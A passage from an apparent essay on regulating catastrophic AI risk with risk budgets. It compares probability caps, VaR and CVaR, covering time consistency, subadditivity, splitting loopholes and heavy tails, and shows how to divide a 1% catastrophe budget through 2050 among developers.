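With B = 1% and h = 0.5%, b is 0.5025%. Conditioning on survival adds only 0.0025 percentage points to the remaining 0.5%. With h = 1%, b is zero, so no further risk is allowed.

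This works when the later hazards are known in advance. Planners usually learn about them as they go, and Wang and Gros give a rule for that case. Whenever planners revise a plan, the new plan must be at least as safe from that point on as the old plan would have been. Wang and Gros prove that this rule preserves the original guarantee for the whole mission. A regulator who wants room for revisions can start with a safer plan than necessary and let each revision use a small, fixed part of the extra safety.

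Suppose a plan has a 0.5% risk in year 1, after which an audit reports on a safety technique. There is a 90% chance that the technique is sound and the remaining risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and the remaining risk is 4.1%. The average remaining risk is 0.5%, so the plan's total risk is just under 1%. If the technique proved sound, planners who reset the cap would take a fresh 1% risk instead of 0.1%. Even if they kept to the old plan when the technique proved flawed, the total would rise to 1.8%.

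The flawed case shows a drawback of keeping to the original total. Wang and Gros note that a plan can satisfy its total limit and still leave a much higher risk from some point onwards. Under their rule, the planners could carry on at 4.1%, because the original 1% already included the chance of a bad audit. A regulator would probably want them to stop at that point, and can require this without weakening the guarantee, provided that stopping is at least as safe as carrying on.

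### Whether survived risk should count

Carrying an allowance forward means that a risk counts against the budget even after it has passed without harm. A reasonable objection is that this looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let losses they can't recover influence what they do next. Suppose two countries are identical, except that last year one ran a 0.9% risk and survived, while the other took no risk. Each can now accept a 0.5% risk in exchange for a medicine that would save a million lives. Under a 1% budget, only the second country may go ahead, even though the possible deaths and the expected benefits are the same in both.

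An exhausted budget can also be impossible to comply with. If models already in use carry some state hazard, the remaining risk can't be zero, and a rule that allows no more risk doesn't help the regulator identify the least bad option.

However, a total that leaves out survived risk doesn't limit cumulative risk. Someone who accepted the scheme in year 1 because it promised a 1% total would face a 63% risk over a century. Their successors would have the same complaint, since each generation's 1% comes on top of all the earlier ones. Ord's term for the alternative is *existential security*, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He calls for a "strict risk budget over our entire future", which he describes as a non-renewable resource.

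The objection is right about a single decision, which should depend on what can still happen. But a regulator that announces a limit on total risk is making a promise about a series of decisions, and it can keep that promise only by counting the risk from earlier ones. If a later risk is worth taking after the limit has been reached, the regulator can raise the limit openly, so that the public at least knows the original promise no longer holds.

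### Yearly limits on conditional value-at-risk

CVaR is subadditive, so if two years each have a CVaR of at most 10 when assessed today, their combined CVaR is at most 20. But a limit that renews every year applies to year 2 at the start of year 2, when people know more. Both years can then meet the limit even though their combined CVaR, assessed today, exceeds 20.

Take α = 1% and two situations that the world might be in next year:

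- In the first, there is a sure loss of 10, so CVaR is 10.
- In the second, there is a 0.01% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise no loss. The worst 1% consists of 0.01% at 1,000 and 0.99% at 0, so CVaR is (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0) / 1 = 10.

Now suppose that today each situation is equally likely. Seen from today, there is a 0.005% chance of losing 1,000, a 50% chance of losing 10, and a 49.995% chance of losing nothing. The worst 1% consists of 0.005% at 1,000 and 0.995% at 10:

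CVaR = (0.005 × 1,000 + 0.995 × 10) / 1 = 5 + 9.95 = 14.95

A regulator with a CVaR limit of 10 would fail year 2 if it checked today, but will pass it when the year arrives, whichever situation occurs. The CVaR is higher today because losses of 10 from the first situation replace the outcomes with no loss that fill 99% of the tail in the second situation. If year 1 also brings a certain loss of 10, each year meets its limit of 10 when it arrives, but the CVaR of the two-year total, measured today, is 24.95.

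The gap is bounded as long as losses are never negative. Suppose every situation has a CVaR of at most 10, and let u be the share of one situation's outcomes that fall in today's worst 1%. Those outcomes add at most 10 × u to that situation's expected loss if u is above 1%, and at most 10 × 1% otherwise. Either way, they add less than 10 × (u + 1%). Since u averages 1% across all situations, the losses in today's tail have a total expected value below 10 × 2%. Dividing by 1% gives a CVaR below 20. Over ten years, yearly limits of 10 add up to 100 but only guarantee a total CVaR below 190, because year 1 contributes at most 10 and each later year less than 20.

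### What time consistency requires

Mathematicians call the study of such reversals time consistency. Weak time consistency requires that a position be acceptable today if it will be acceptable tomorrow whatever the news. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007) showed in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman’s principle* that CVaR fails even this requirement. Their example has six equally likely outcomes and an α of 2/3, so CVaR averages the worst two-thirds of outcomes. After one piece of news, an investor loses 10, gains 12 or gains 14. After the other, the investor loses 20 in one outcome and gains 22 in the other two. The worst two outcomes average to a gain of 1 in both cases, so the position will be acceptable tomorrow whatever the news. But the worst four of all six outcomes are −20, −10, 12 and 14, which average to a loss of 1, so the position is unacceptable today.

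VaR passes the weak test, as *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) reports. A probability cap passes because if tomorrow's chance of a catastrophe will be at most 1% in every case, today's chance is an average of those figures and can't be above 1%. This is an advantage over CVaR, but it concerns one loss assessed at two dates. A cap of 1% a year still permits a 9.6% chance of catastrophe over ten years, because each year brings a new chance of loss.

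VaR fails a stronger test, which requires that if one plan will be no riskier than another tomorrow in every case, it is no riskier today. *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives* (Cheridito and Stadje, 2009) shows that this failure can make people act inconsistently. Suppose an audit has an even chance of finding a flaw. If it finds one, plan A is certain to lose 50 and plan B has a 1.5% chance of losing 100. If it doesn't, neither plan loses anything.

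| | VaR at α = 1% if there is a flaw | VaR if there is no flaw | VaR today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Plan B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Today plan B's chance of a loss is 0.75%, which is too small to affect VaR. Someone who minimises VaR would choose plan B now but want to switch to plan A if the audit found a flaw.

CVaR also fails the stronger test. Pflug and Pichler (2015) compare two plans in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*. The first plan has the lower CVaR today, 47 against 49, but the higher CVaR after either possible piece of news, 47 against 46 or 46 against 45. They show that changing the tail probability according to the news removes this inconsistency. In the 14.95 example, the regulator would assess the sure loss at α = 1.99% and the rare catastrophe at α = 0.01%, which gives CVaRs of 10 and 1,000. Weighting these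 by their shares of today's tail, 99.5% and 0.5%, recovers 14.95. But the right tail probabilities depend on the losses, so a regulator can't write them into a rule beforehand.

Cheridito and Stadje instead build the measure one period at a time. The regulator calculates next year's CVaR in each situation, treats those values as losses, and takes their CVaR today. The resulting measure is coherent and time-consistent. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), every time-consistent measure is composed of one-period measures in this way.

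The composed score can be well below or far above the average over the worst 1% of outcomes, though. For the even chance between the two situations, it is 10 rather than 14.95. For an example in the other direction, suppose there is a 1% chance of discovering a flaw next year and, if one is discovered, a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000. The loss has a probability of 0.01%, so its CVaR today is 10. The composed score is 1,000, because the flaw makes up the entire worst 1% at the first stage and the loss makes up the entire worst 1% at the second. With three such stages, the score would still be 1,000 for a one-in-a-million loss.

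*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) restates the result that, among coherent measures that depend only on the probabilities of different losses, only the average loss and the worst possible loss are time-consistent. A regulator who wants to use one such measure every year, without adjusting or composing it, is therefore limited to these two. The worst possible loss from advanced AI is human extinction under almost any plan, so that measure is usually the same for safe and reckless plans. The average loss adds up exactly over years, but it gives catastrophes no extra weight.

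## What conditional value-at-risk repairs and what it leaves open

Within a single year, CVaR avoids the failure that makes VaR unsafe to add up. Take again developers who each have a 0.9% chance of causing a loss of 100, with α at 1%. One developer's worst 1% of outcomes consists of 0.9 percentage points at a loss of 100 and 0.1 points at no loss:

CVaR = (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0) / 1 = 90

If two such developers are independent, both cause a catastrophe in 0.0081% of outcomes. The rest of the worst 1% consists of outcomes in which only one does:

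CVaR = (0.0081 × 200 + 0.9919 × 100) / 1 = 100.8

The separate CVaRs add up to 180, more than the combined CVaR of 100.8. A supervisor who added them would overestimate the combined risk, whereas adding the separate VaRs would give zero. For ten independent developers, the separate CVaRs add up to 900 and the combined CVaR is 135.6.

CVaR also gives sensible answers when catastrophes share causes. These are the cases from before, with ten developers at 0.9% each:

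| Relation between the ten catastrophes | Chance of at least one | Combined CVaR at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 9.0% | 100 |
| Independent | 8.6% | 135.6 |
| Shared weakness, present one year in ten | 6.6% | 248.1 |
| Eight fail together | 1.125% | 800 |
| All ten fail together | 0.9% | 900 |

VaR fell from 800 to 0 between the last two rows, although the worst case had got worse. CVaR rises from 800 to 900.

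The first row shows a weakness of CVaR, though. Ten developers whose catastrophes are mutually exclusive are together ten times as likely to cause one as a single developer, but CVaR rises only from 90 to 100. Once losses of 100 fill the worst 1% of outcomes, CVaR stays at 100 however likely those losses become, even if one catastrophe a year is certain.

### Why CVaR is subadditive

The proof that CVaR is subadditive is short. CVaR at α = 1% is the highest average loss over any choice of 1% of probability, including part of an outcome where necessary, and subadditivity follows from this. *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (2023) proves this characterization of CVaR.

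Let T be the worst 1% of outcomes for the combined loss L + M. The average of L + M over T is the average of L over T plus the average of M over T. But T may not be the worst 1% for L alone, so the average of L over T is at most CVaR(L). In the same way, the average of M over T is at most CVaR(M). Therefore

CVaR(L + M) ≤ CVaR(L) + CVaR(M)

In the example with two developers, each loses 50.4 on average over the pair's worst 1%, because usually only one of them has failed. Over its own worst 1%, each loses 90 on average. The argument doesn't work for VaR because VaR is the smallest loss in the tail, not the average.

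### Charges, shared limits and caps

Subadditivity guarantees different things under different kinds of rule, and it is most useful when the rule is a charge, such as required capital, that a regulator adds up over units. Banks already face such charges. According to *Informative Risk Measures in the Banking Industry* (2025), the new international rules base capital for market risk on CVaR at α = 2.5%. But for defaults in a bank's trading book they use VaR at α = 0.1% over one year, even though defaults are the yes-or-no kind of loss for which VaR is least reliable.

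Splitting a risk can't lower the total charge if the charge is CVaR. The holding company in Galichon's example reduced its VaR from $400 million to zero by splitting its risk among ten subsidiaries. Before the split, its CVaR at α = 1% is $1,000 million, because the $1,000 million loss has a probability of exactly 1%. Each subsidiary has at most a 1% chance of paying anything, so its CVaR is its expected loss divided by 1%. The expected losses add up to $18 million, so the ten charges add up to $1,800 million, which is $800 million more than the charge before the split.

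Under CVaR, a firm can't gain by giving its subsidiaries different tail probabilities either. Blanchet, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation*, restate a result of Embrechts and colleagues that covers both measures. The subsidiaries' tolerances add up under VaR, but only the largest one counts under CVaR, so the total CVaR of five subsidiaries at 1% each can't be lower than the CVaR of the whole firm at 1%.

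A charge makes risk expensive but doesn't limit it, since a firm that can afford more capital can take more risk. The nearest equivalent for AI is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring developers of foundation models to carry insurance with high limits for specific catastrophic risks, and barring them from getting it from a pure captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures. The premium would be a charge, though not necessarily one based on CVaR. The proposal depends largely on liability law, so it works poorly for diffuse harms and for harms that nobody can trace to a particular developer.

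A regulator can cap total CVaR by giving developers CVaR limits that add up to the cap. If three developers stay within limits of 50, 30 and 20, their combined CVaR can't exceed 100, however their losses are related. With VaR, the regulator would have to work out the worst possible dependence between their losses. Blanchet and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for discrete losses, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

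Giving every developer the same CVaR cap c guarantees much less because, as with any coherent measure, n developers can reach a combined score of n × c. With a cap of 90, every developer in the 0.9% example complies, but two independent developers have a combined CVaR of 100.8, and ten that all fail together have 900. Replacing VaR with CVaR therefore doesn't repair a per-developer cap unless the limits also add up to a total the regulator has chosen.

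A firm can pass any such cap by dividing its loss into enough equal shares, without Galichon's slices or lotteries. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so its CVaR is 1,000. If 20 subsidiaries each agree to bear a twentieth of any loss, each has a CVaR of 50. With 100 subsidiaries, each has a CVaR of 10. The CVaRs still add up to 1,000, so the firm gains nothing from the division under a charge.

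A rule might accidentally divide deaths among developers, though no contract can. If five developers contribute to one catastrophe and an assessor assigns each a fifth of the deaths, each developer's CVaR is a fifth of what it would be if the whole catastrophe counted against it. The regulator can avoid this by counting the whole harm against every contributor. The CVaRs then add up to more than the real total, so the rule is stricter than necessary but not unsafe.

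### From a CVaR limit to a probability

A limit on total CVaR also limits the probability of catastrophe. Let X be the total harm in a year, which can't be negative, and suppose that its CVaR at level α is at most C. Then for any loss L above C,

P(X ≥ L) ≤ αC / L

Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić (2018), in *Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage*, derive this bound for financial firms that can't pay their debts. Let q be the chance of a loss of at least L. If q were more than α, every outcome in the worst α would have a loss of at least L, so CVaR would be at least L, which is above its limit C. Therefore q is at most α, and all the losses of L or more fit within the worst α of outcomes. They contribute at least q × L to the tail, and the other outcomes there contribute at least zero, so CVaR is at least qL/α. Because CVaR is at most C, q is at most αC/L.

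Suppose a regulator sets α = 1% and limits total CVaR to 1,000 deaths. The bound gives:

| Total deaths in the year | Highest probability permitted |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion or more | 1 in 100 million |

A VaR limit of 1,000 deaths at the same α would allow a 1% chance of a billion deaths. The CVaR limit works like a list that gives each number of deaths a maximum probability, inversely proportional to that number. Developers can't reach every maximum at once, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths already uses the whole limit.

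The bound covers total harm, so it includes catastrophes that no developer causes alone. In the earlier case of three developers who cause 4,000 deaths each, the chance of 12,000 deaths is at most 0.083%. To keep the chance of 10,000 deaths at or below 0.1%, a regulator must set the CVaR limit at 0.1% × 10,000 / 1%, or 1,000 deaths.

However, the bound doesn't cover losses of C or less. A thousand deaths every year would comply with the limit in the table, so a regulator needs a separate rule for routine harm.

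Some proposals for AI use average harm instead of a tail measure. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period and builds a risk budget on that definition. Expected harm equals CVaR at α = 100%, so the bound becomes the average harm divided by L, which is Markov's inequality. To get the same ceilings as in the table, the regulator would have to cap average harm at 10 deaths a year. Ten routine deaths would then use up the whole allowance, whereas under the CVaR limit they would use 10 of the 1,000. Average harm adds up exactly, but CVaR is more practical where a technology also causes a steady number of ordinary accidents.

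### Losses that can happen only once

Human extinction can't happen twice in a year, and it comes in only one size. If K is the loss from extinction and p is its probability, and the calculation leaves out all other harm, then

CVaR = K × p / α if p is at most α, and K if p is higher

CVaR rises in proportion to the probability of extinction until that probability reaches α, then stays constant at K. With α at 1%, CVaR is 0.1K for a 0.1% chance of extinction, 0.9K for a 0.9% chance, and K for both a 2% chance and a 50% chance.

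Suppose ten developers each have a 0.9% chance of being the one that causes extinction. Only one of them can be, so the chances add up to 9%. The combined CVaR is K, only a ninth more than for a single developer, although extinction is ten times as likely. The combined CVaR would still exceed any limit below K, but a regulator who watched only its size would see little change.

Adding up the developers' separate CVaRs works better. As long as each probability is at most α, the sum is K × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / α. Capping this sum at C is the same as capping the sum of the probabilities at αC/K. For example, if α is 1% and C is a tenth of K, the probabilities may add up to at most 0.1%.

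The regulator could impose that limit directly on the probabilities, and the union bound would cap the total probability. This would also avoid choosing a value for K, which might be eight billion deaths or, on some views, the loss of all future generations as well. For extinction alone, CVaR therefore adds little to a limit on summed probabilities.

CVaR is more useful for catastrophes that differ in size, but extinction can dominate the calculation if the regulator includes it. In the earlier example with four possible outcomes, the result was 600,400 deaths. Moving 0.01 percentage points of probability from "no incident" to eight billion deaths would raise it to about 80.6 million, and nearly all of that figure would come from one very uncertain estimate. It is probably better to limit the summed probability of extinction separately and use CVaR for disasters that humanity would survive.

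### Losses with an infinite average

CVaR is also uninformative when losses are so heavy-tailed that their average is infinite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) points out that for a power law with a tail index of 1 or less, CVaR can be infinite while VaR is always finite. A developer whose CVaR is infinite exceeds any finite limit, and CVaR can't distinguish it from a slightly less dangerous developer whose CVaR is also infinite. Subadditivity still holds, but only trivially, because both sides of the inequality are infinite.

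Diversification also increases the risk from such losses. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) compares someone who bears one whole loss with someone who bears a tenth of each of ten independent losses of the same kind. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution, the standard power law, with an infinite mean, the second person is more likely to lose more than any given amount above the smallest possible loss. Sharing makes each loss smaller but more frequent, and with tails this heavy the higher frequency matters more. The result requires an infinite mean, but it extends to losses that occur only if a rare event triggers them, which makes it relevant to catastrophes. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) reviews later extensions, including some to losses with different distributions.

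Harm from AI may have an upper limit, but so do monetary losses, and Chen and Wang (2024) argue in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that infinite-mean models still often fit the data better. Studies they cite estimate the tail index at between 0.6 and 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics and major earthquakes. Imposing an upper limit on losses makes the mean finite, but Chen and Wang warn that the results may then vary or be misleading.

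CVaR can vary widely with the assumed maximum loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance of more than 1,000 deaths in a year, and the distribution above that point follows a power law with a tail index of 0.65. VaR at α = 1% is 1,000. If the analyst caps annual deaths at 1 million, CVaR is about 30,000. If the cap is 8 billion, CVaR is about 743,000, or 25 times as high. The data may not help the analyst choose between these caps, because no event close to either has occurred.

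A maximum loss doesn't necessarily restore the benefits of diversification either. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* shows that if the maximum applies to the pooled loss, pooling still doesn't reduce value-at-risk at any level. The world's population sets this kind of maximum, because it limits the total harm from all developers.

Even when the mean is finite, estimating CVaR takes a lot of data. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) finds that with N observations of a power-law loss, an analyst who knows only that the mean is finite can't generally estimate CVaR at an α below some constant divided by N. At α = 1%, this suggests roughly a hundred observations or more, depending on the constant. There are no observations of AI catastrophes, so any estimate has to come from models and expert judgment, and for CVaR these have to supply severity as well as probability.

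CVaR forecasts are also harder to check than VaR forecasts. VaR is "elicitable", meaning that some scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the true value. *Informative Risk Measures in the Banking Industry* notes that CVaR is not elicitable, and that this caused a decade of debate over the bank rules. The difference matters less for AI catastrophes, since there are no outcomes to score forecasts against. It could matter if a regulator first tested assessors on smaller incidents.

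### People who don't bear the worst losses

A limit may also fail to restrain traders with limited liability, who keep their gains but can't lose more than a fixed amount. In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, Armstrong and Brigo (2020) prove that a limit on any coherent measure doesn't restrain such a trader at all if there are trades available that cost nothing, have some chance of a gain, and have a risk score of zero or less.

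Selling insurance against a very rare disaster can be a trade of this kind. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, and buyers pay $2 million for a promise of $1 billion if it does. The seller loses $998 million in 0.001% of cases and gains $2 million in the rest. At α = 1%,

CVaR = (0.001 × 998 − 0.999 × 2) / 1 = −1

in millions of dollars. CVaR therefore treats the promise as a gain of $1 million. A trader who makes a thousand identical promises has a CVaR of minus $1 billion, and would lose almost $1 trillion in the disaster. This follows from positive homogeneity, because if the score is negative, making the position larger only improves it.

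The buyers in this example pay 200 times the expected loss. Armstrong and Brigo show that in an idealised market where people can trade any payoff, the loophole exists at α = 1% if some outcomes cost at least 100 times their probability. For options on the S&P 500, they found that whether the loophole exists depends heavily on the model of share prices. Under some realistic models, CVaR limits were ineffective even at very low α. VaR limits are weaker than CVaR limits, so switching back to VaR would not help.

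Like Righi and Moresco's side bets, the loophole works only when gains can cancel losses, so a rule that counts only deaths closes it. Under such a rule, doing more of a dangerous activity raises CVaR until it reaches the limit. A CVaR limit on harm alone is therefore much harder to get around than the limit in Armstrong and Brigo's model.

A related weakness is that CVaR at α = 1% gives the same score to a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths as to a 0.001% chance of 1 million. A developer whose assets would be wiped out in either case may not care which risk it runs, but the public might care a great deal.

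Armstrong and Brigo recommend limits based on expected utility, in which the weight of a loss grows faster than its size. If the score is the average of the squared number of deaths, the 1% chance of 1,000 deaths scores 10,000 and the 0.001% chance of 1 million deaths scores 10 million. In the simple kind of market they analyse, such limits do restrain their traders as long as there is no risk-free way to make money from nothing.

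But such a measure restores the incentive to split. If ten units each bear a tenth of the 1,000 deaths, each scores 100, and the total falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The regulator has to choose between a measure that penalises size and one whose total doesn't fall when a firm divides its risk.

*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) offers another remedy, which is to apply the limit throughout the trading period. Armstrong and Brigo's limits apply only once, at the start. For AI, this would favour assessing risk repeatedly during development, although renewing a CVaR limit raises the time-consistency problems already described.

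### Mergers that leave more losses uncovered

If splitting raises a CVaR charge, merging can lower it, sometimes by too much. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* gives an example with two insurers whose losses are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If either loss is above 0.9, the two are equal. Otherwise they are independent.

At α = 15%, each insurer must hold 0.925 in capital, for a total of 1.85. If they merge, the requirement falls to 1.8. The average loss that capital doesn't cover rises from about 0.006 to 0.01, because the insurers' worst years coincide and the merged insurer holds less capital.

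When failures are independent, merging developers usually reduces the average uncovered loss. If two AI developers, each with a 0.9% annual chance of catastrophe, each carried insurance equal to their CVaR of 90, a catastrophe at either would leave 10 uncovered, and their combined uncovered loss would average 0.18 a year. If they merged and carried 100.8, only a double catastrophe would exceed their cover, and the average uncovered loss would be about 0.008 a year.

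A regulator might want a rule under which merging does not increase the uncovered loss in any outcome. The paper proves that such a rule allows no reduction in capital when both firms' losses can exceed their capital at once. It proposes a compromise, the "regulator's condition", which adds the cost of holding capital to the average uncovered loss and requires that a merger not raise the total. If capital costs ε for each unit held, CVaR meets this condition at any α of ε or less. VaR at α = ε also meets it, and gives the lowest total of any capital requirement. The case for CVaR over VaR is therefore weaker for setting an efficient amount of capital than for preventing splitting.

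The objection applies to money set aside to pay for losses. It does not apply to a direct limit on harm, which has no capital to reduce, and two developers that merge without changing their activities cause as many deaths as before. The objection would matter for compulsory insurance, since a merged developer might carry too little cover for a year in which both halves fail from the same cause.

Limited liability gives owners a reason to keep the companies separate, while the regulator here wants the opposite. But the paper notes that separation can also benefit the public, because removing the barriers between companies typically raises the chance that they all fail at once.

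### Benefits that offset harm

A company's owners are often not the ones who suffer when it fails. Koch-Medina, Moreno-Bromberg and Munari (2014), in *Capital adequacy tests and limited liability of financial institutions*, argue that a test meant to protect creditors should ignore how much money the owners make in good outcomes, because creditors get none of it. They call this property surplus invariance. A VaR test that caps the chance of default at α has this property, but a CVaR test doesn't.

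Suppose two firms each have a 0.5% chance of falling 100 short of their debts. In all other outcomes, firm A has a surplus of 100 and firm B has a surplus of 50. The worst 1% of outcomes for each firm is therefore half shortfall and half surplus. Firm A's CVaR is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, and firm B's is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25. If a test requires a CVaR of zero or less, A passes and B fails, although their creditors face the same losses.

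Koch-Medina and colleagues show that a test that is both coherent and surplus invariant must, essentially, forbid default in a chosen set of scenarios and place no restriction on what happens in the others. If the set includes every scenario, a firm passes only if it can never default.

To avoid this problem, the 2018 paper describes applying CVaR to the shortfall alone and counting any surplus as zero. Firms A and B then both score 50. If the regulator sets a positive limit on this score, the test is surplus invariant and still gives credit for diversification, but the set of acceptable firms is no longer coherent. The αC/L bound follows from this form of the limit.

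For AI, the equivalent is to count harm without subtracting benefits. Suppose a system has a 0.5% chance of killing a million people and otherwise saves a million lives with new medicines. If lives saved cancel deaths, its CVaR at α = 1% is zero. If only deaths count, its CVaR is 500,000. The benefits still matter to whether the system is worth building, but the people saved wouldn't necessarily be the people killed. A regulator can weigh the two openly when it sets the limit, rather than offsetting them inside the formula.

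Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić urge caution about applying their results because their model assumes that surplus benefits only the owners. A profitable firm may last longer, which can also benefit its creditors and society. Similarly, a profitable AI developer could spend more on safety. If it does, the effect should appear as a lower estimated probability of harm, so the rule doesn't need to deduct the profit as well.

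*Unexpected shortfalls of expected Shortfall* (2016) concludes that rules based on CVaR don't necessarily protect creditors much better than rules based on VaR, and that firms may be able to exploit differences between countries. The problem is that the same CVaR test can give different results in different currencies. If the shortfall in firm A's example occurs when a foreign currency is worth half as much as usual, it counts as 200 in that currency while the surplus still counts as 100. The firm's CVaR in the foreign currency is then 50 instead of zero, so it passes at home and fails abroad. A VaR test that depends only on whether the firm defaults gives the same result in both currencies.

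CVaR still depends on the choice of units even when it counts only harm. If one country measures AI catastrophes in deaths and another in economic damage, a developer whose main risk is a financial collapse could have a low CVaR in the first and a high one in the second. Under a probability cap, the developer would get the same result in both countries, as long as they agree on which outcomes count as catastrophes.

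## Setting a total limit and dividing it

A regulator can add up probability limits over developers, and CVaR limits too, but a sum that comes out too high protects nobody. A budget avoids this by starting with the total. The regulator works in this order:

1. Fix the event that the budget covers, the highest acceptable probability of that event, and the horizon, meaning the period over which the probability applies.
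2. Hold back a reserve for risks that belong to no single developer and for developers that have yet to enter.
3. Divide the rest into shares that add up to it.
4. Say in advance what happens when a developer uses up its share.

Two proposals for AI already use risk budgets on a smaller scale. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) lets a developer divide a total amount of risk among different capabilities, so a developer that focuses on coding might allocate more of it to AI-enabled cyberattacks. *CENTRY* divides one AI system's budget among its datasets, hardware and models. Budgets can also be added across developers if they all use the same event and period.

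Developers' own frameworks don't define such an event. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks expresses risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. xAI quantifies severity for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no tolerance for loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a more usable definition, covering AI-related catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This excludes a disaster that kills 400 million people, so a regulator might want a second budget for smaller catastrophes.

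The regulator needs a rule for catastrophes that are caused before the budget period ends but kill people after it. If the budget runs through 2050 and counts only deaths before 2051, a developer could release something dangerous in December 2050 and have almost none of the risk count against its share. The regulator can prevent this by assigning each catastrophe to the date of the act that caused it.

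### A budget of 1% through 2050

Suppose a regulator accepts a 1% chance of such a catastrophe from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050, and there are six developers. Six developers over 24 years make 144 developer-years. By the union bound, the total stays within 1% if each developer-year has a risk of at most

1% / (6 × 24) = 1 in 14,400

If the regulator holds back a quarter of the budget, 0.75% remains, and the allowance falls to 1 in 19,200. A cap of 1% a year on each of the same six developers would instead permit a total risk of about 76% if their catastrophes were independent.

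How much stricter than necessary this allowance is depends on what the six developers' risks have in common. With no reserve and every developer exactly at 1 in 14,400, the totals are:

| Relation between the six developers' catastrophes in a year | Total chance through 2050 |
|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0.995% |
| Independent | 0.995% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from one shared cause | 0.58% |
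| One common cause accounts for all of it | 0.17% |

If the risks are independent, dividing the limit wastes almost none of it, because a regulator who knew this could raise each developer's allowance only from 1 in 14,400 to 1 in 14,328. If one common cause drives all the developers' risks, five sixths of the limit goes unused, and each developer could have been allowed 1 in 2,400 without exceeding the total.

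Giving developers that larger allowance based on a theory about common causes would be risky. If each developer ran a risk of 1 in 2,400 and the catastrophes turned out to be independent, the total risk would be 5.8%. Wrongly assuming independence would deprive society of some benefits, but that seems the better mistake.

A seventh developer that enters at the start of 2035 needs 1 in 19,200 a year for 16 years, or 0.083% in total. Three such entrants would use up the whole 0.25% reserve and leave nothing for catastrophes that arise from interactions between models. It is probably better to hold two separate reserves, and to release the part for entrants gradually if nobody enters. The reserve for interactions should also be based on an estimate of that risk. If the risk were 2%, as in the earlier example, it would exceed the entire budget on its own.

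### Using up a share

After the reserve, each developer's share through 2050 is 24 / 19,200, or 0.125%. The developer could use it unevenly, taking almost no risk for five years and then using a large part on one dangerous training run, without changing the total risk. Equal yearly caps don't allow this, so they go unused while models are weak and become very restrictive later.

Nobody can test directly for a risk of 1 in 19,200, so a share of the total limit has to be translated into something an evaluator can check. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The share then determines both the capability threshold and the safeguard, although the link between them still depends on expert judgment.

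*CENTRY* would continually track how much of the budget each component is using and update the estimates as evidence arrives. If an audit finds that last year's risk was 1 in 5,000 and not 1 in 20,000, the regulator should count the higher figure against the budget, since otherwise developers would gain by discovering problems late. But it might count less against a developer that reports the error itself, so that developers have a reason to look for errors.

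Models already in use still carry some risk, so a developer that has used up its share will exceed it unless it withdraws them. The regulator can require each developer either to reserve enough of its share to cover its existing models until the horizon or to withdraw them. A developer whose models carry a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, with 15 years left, would have to reserve 0.03%, about a quarter of its original share.

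A developer that wants more could then buy part of another's share, if the rules allow trading, or ask for some of the reserve.

### Where the method comes from

Safety regulators have divided risk limits for decades. The mathematics that best fits this case comes from optimisation and control engineering, where a *chance constraint* limits the probability that a plan breaks a requirement. A *joint* chance constraint limits the probability that the plan breaks at least one of several requirements.

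Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, describe a small automated aircraft that flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. The passengers want at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone at any point on the way. Computing that probability exactly means integrating over every uncertain position at once, which has no closed formula. The planner therefore gives each requirement i its own limit δᵢ. If every requirement stays within its limit, and

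δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N ≤ Δ

then the chance of breaking any of them is at most Δ, by the union bound. Ono and colleagues credit this step to the mathematician András Prékopa. In 2006 Blackmore and colleagues used it for control, as did Nemirovski and Shapiro, with the same limit for every requirement. Ono and Williams let the limits differ in 2008 and called the method *risk allocation*.

Their example is a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but gains nothing on a straight. A good driver therefore stays well away from the wall on the straights and takes that 0.1% risk at the corners.

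Later papers mostly look for better ways to divide the total limit. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) calls equal limits simple but generally conservative, and sets the limit to zero for requirements that don't affect the chosen route. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) moves unused risk from some requirements to those that the current plan violates. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses the union bound.

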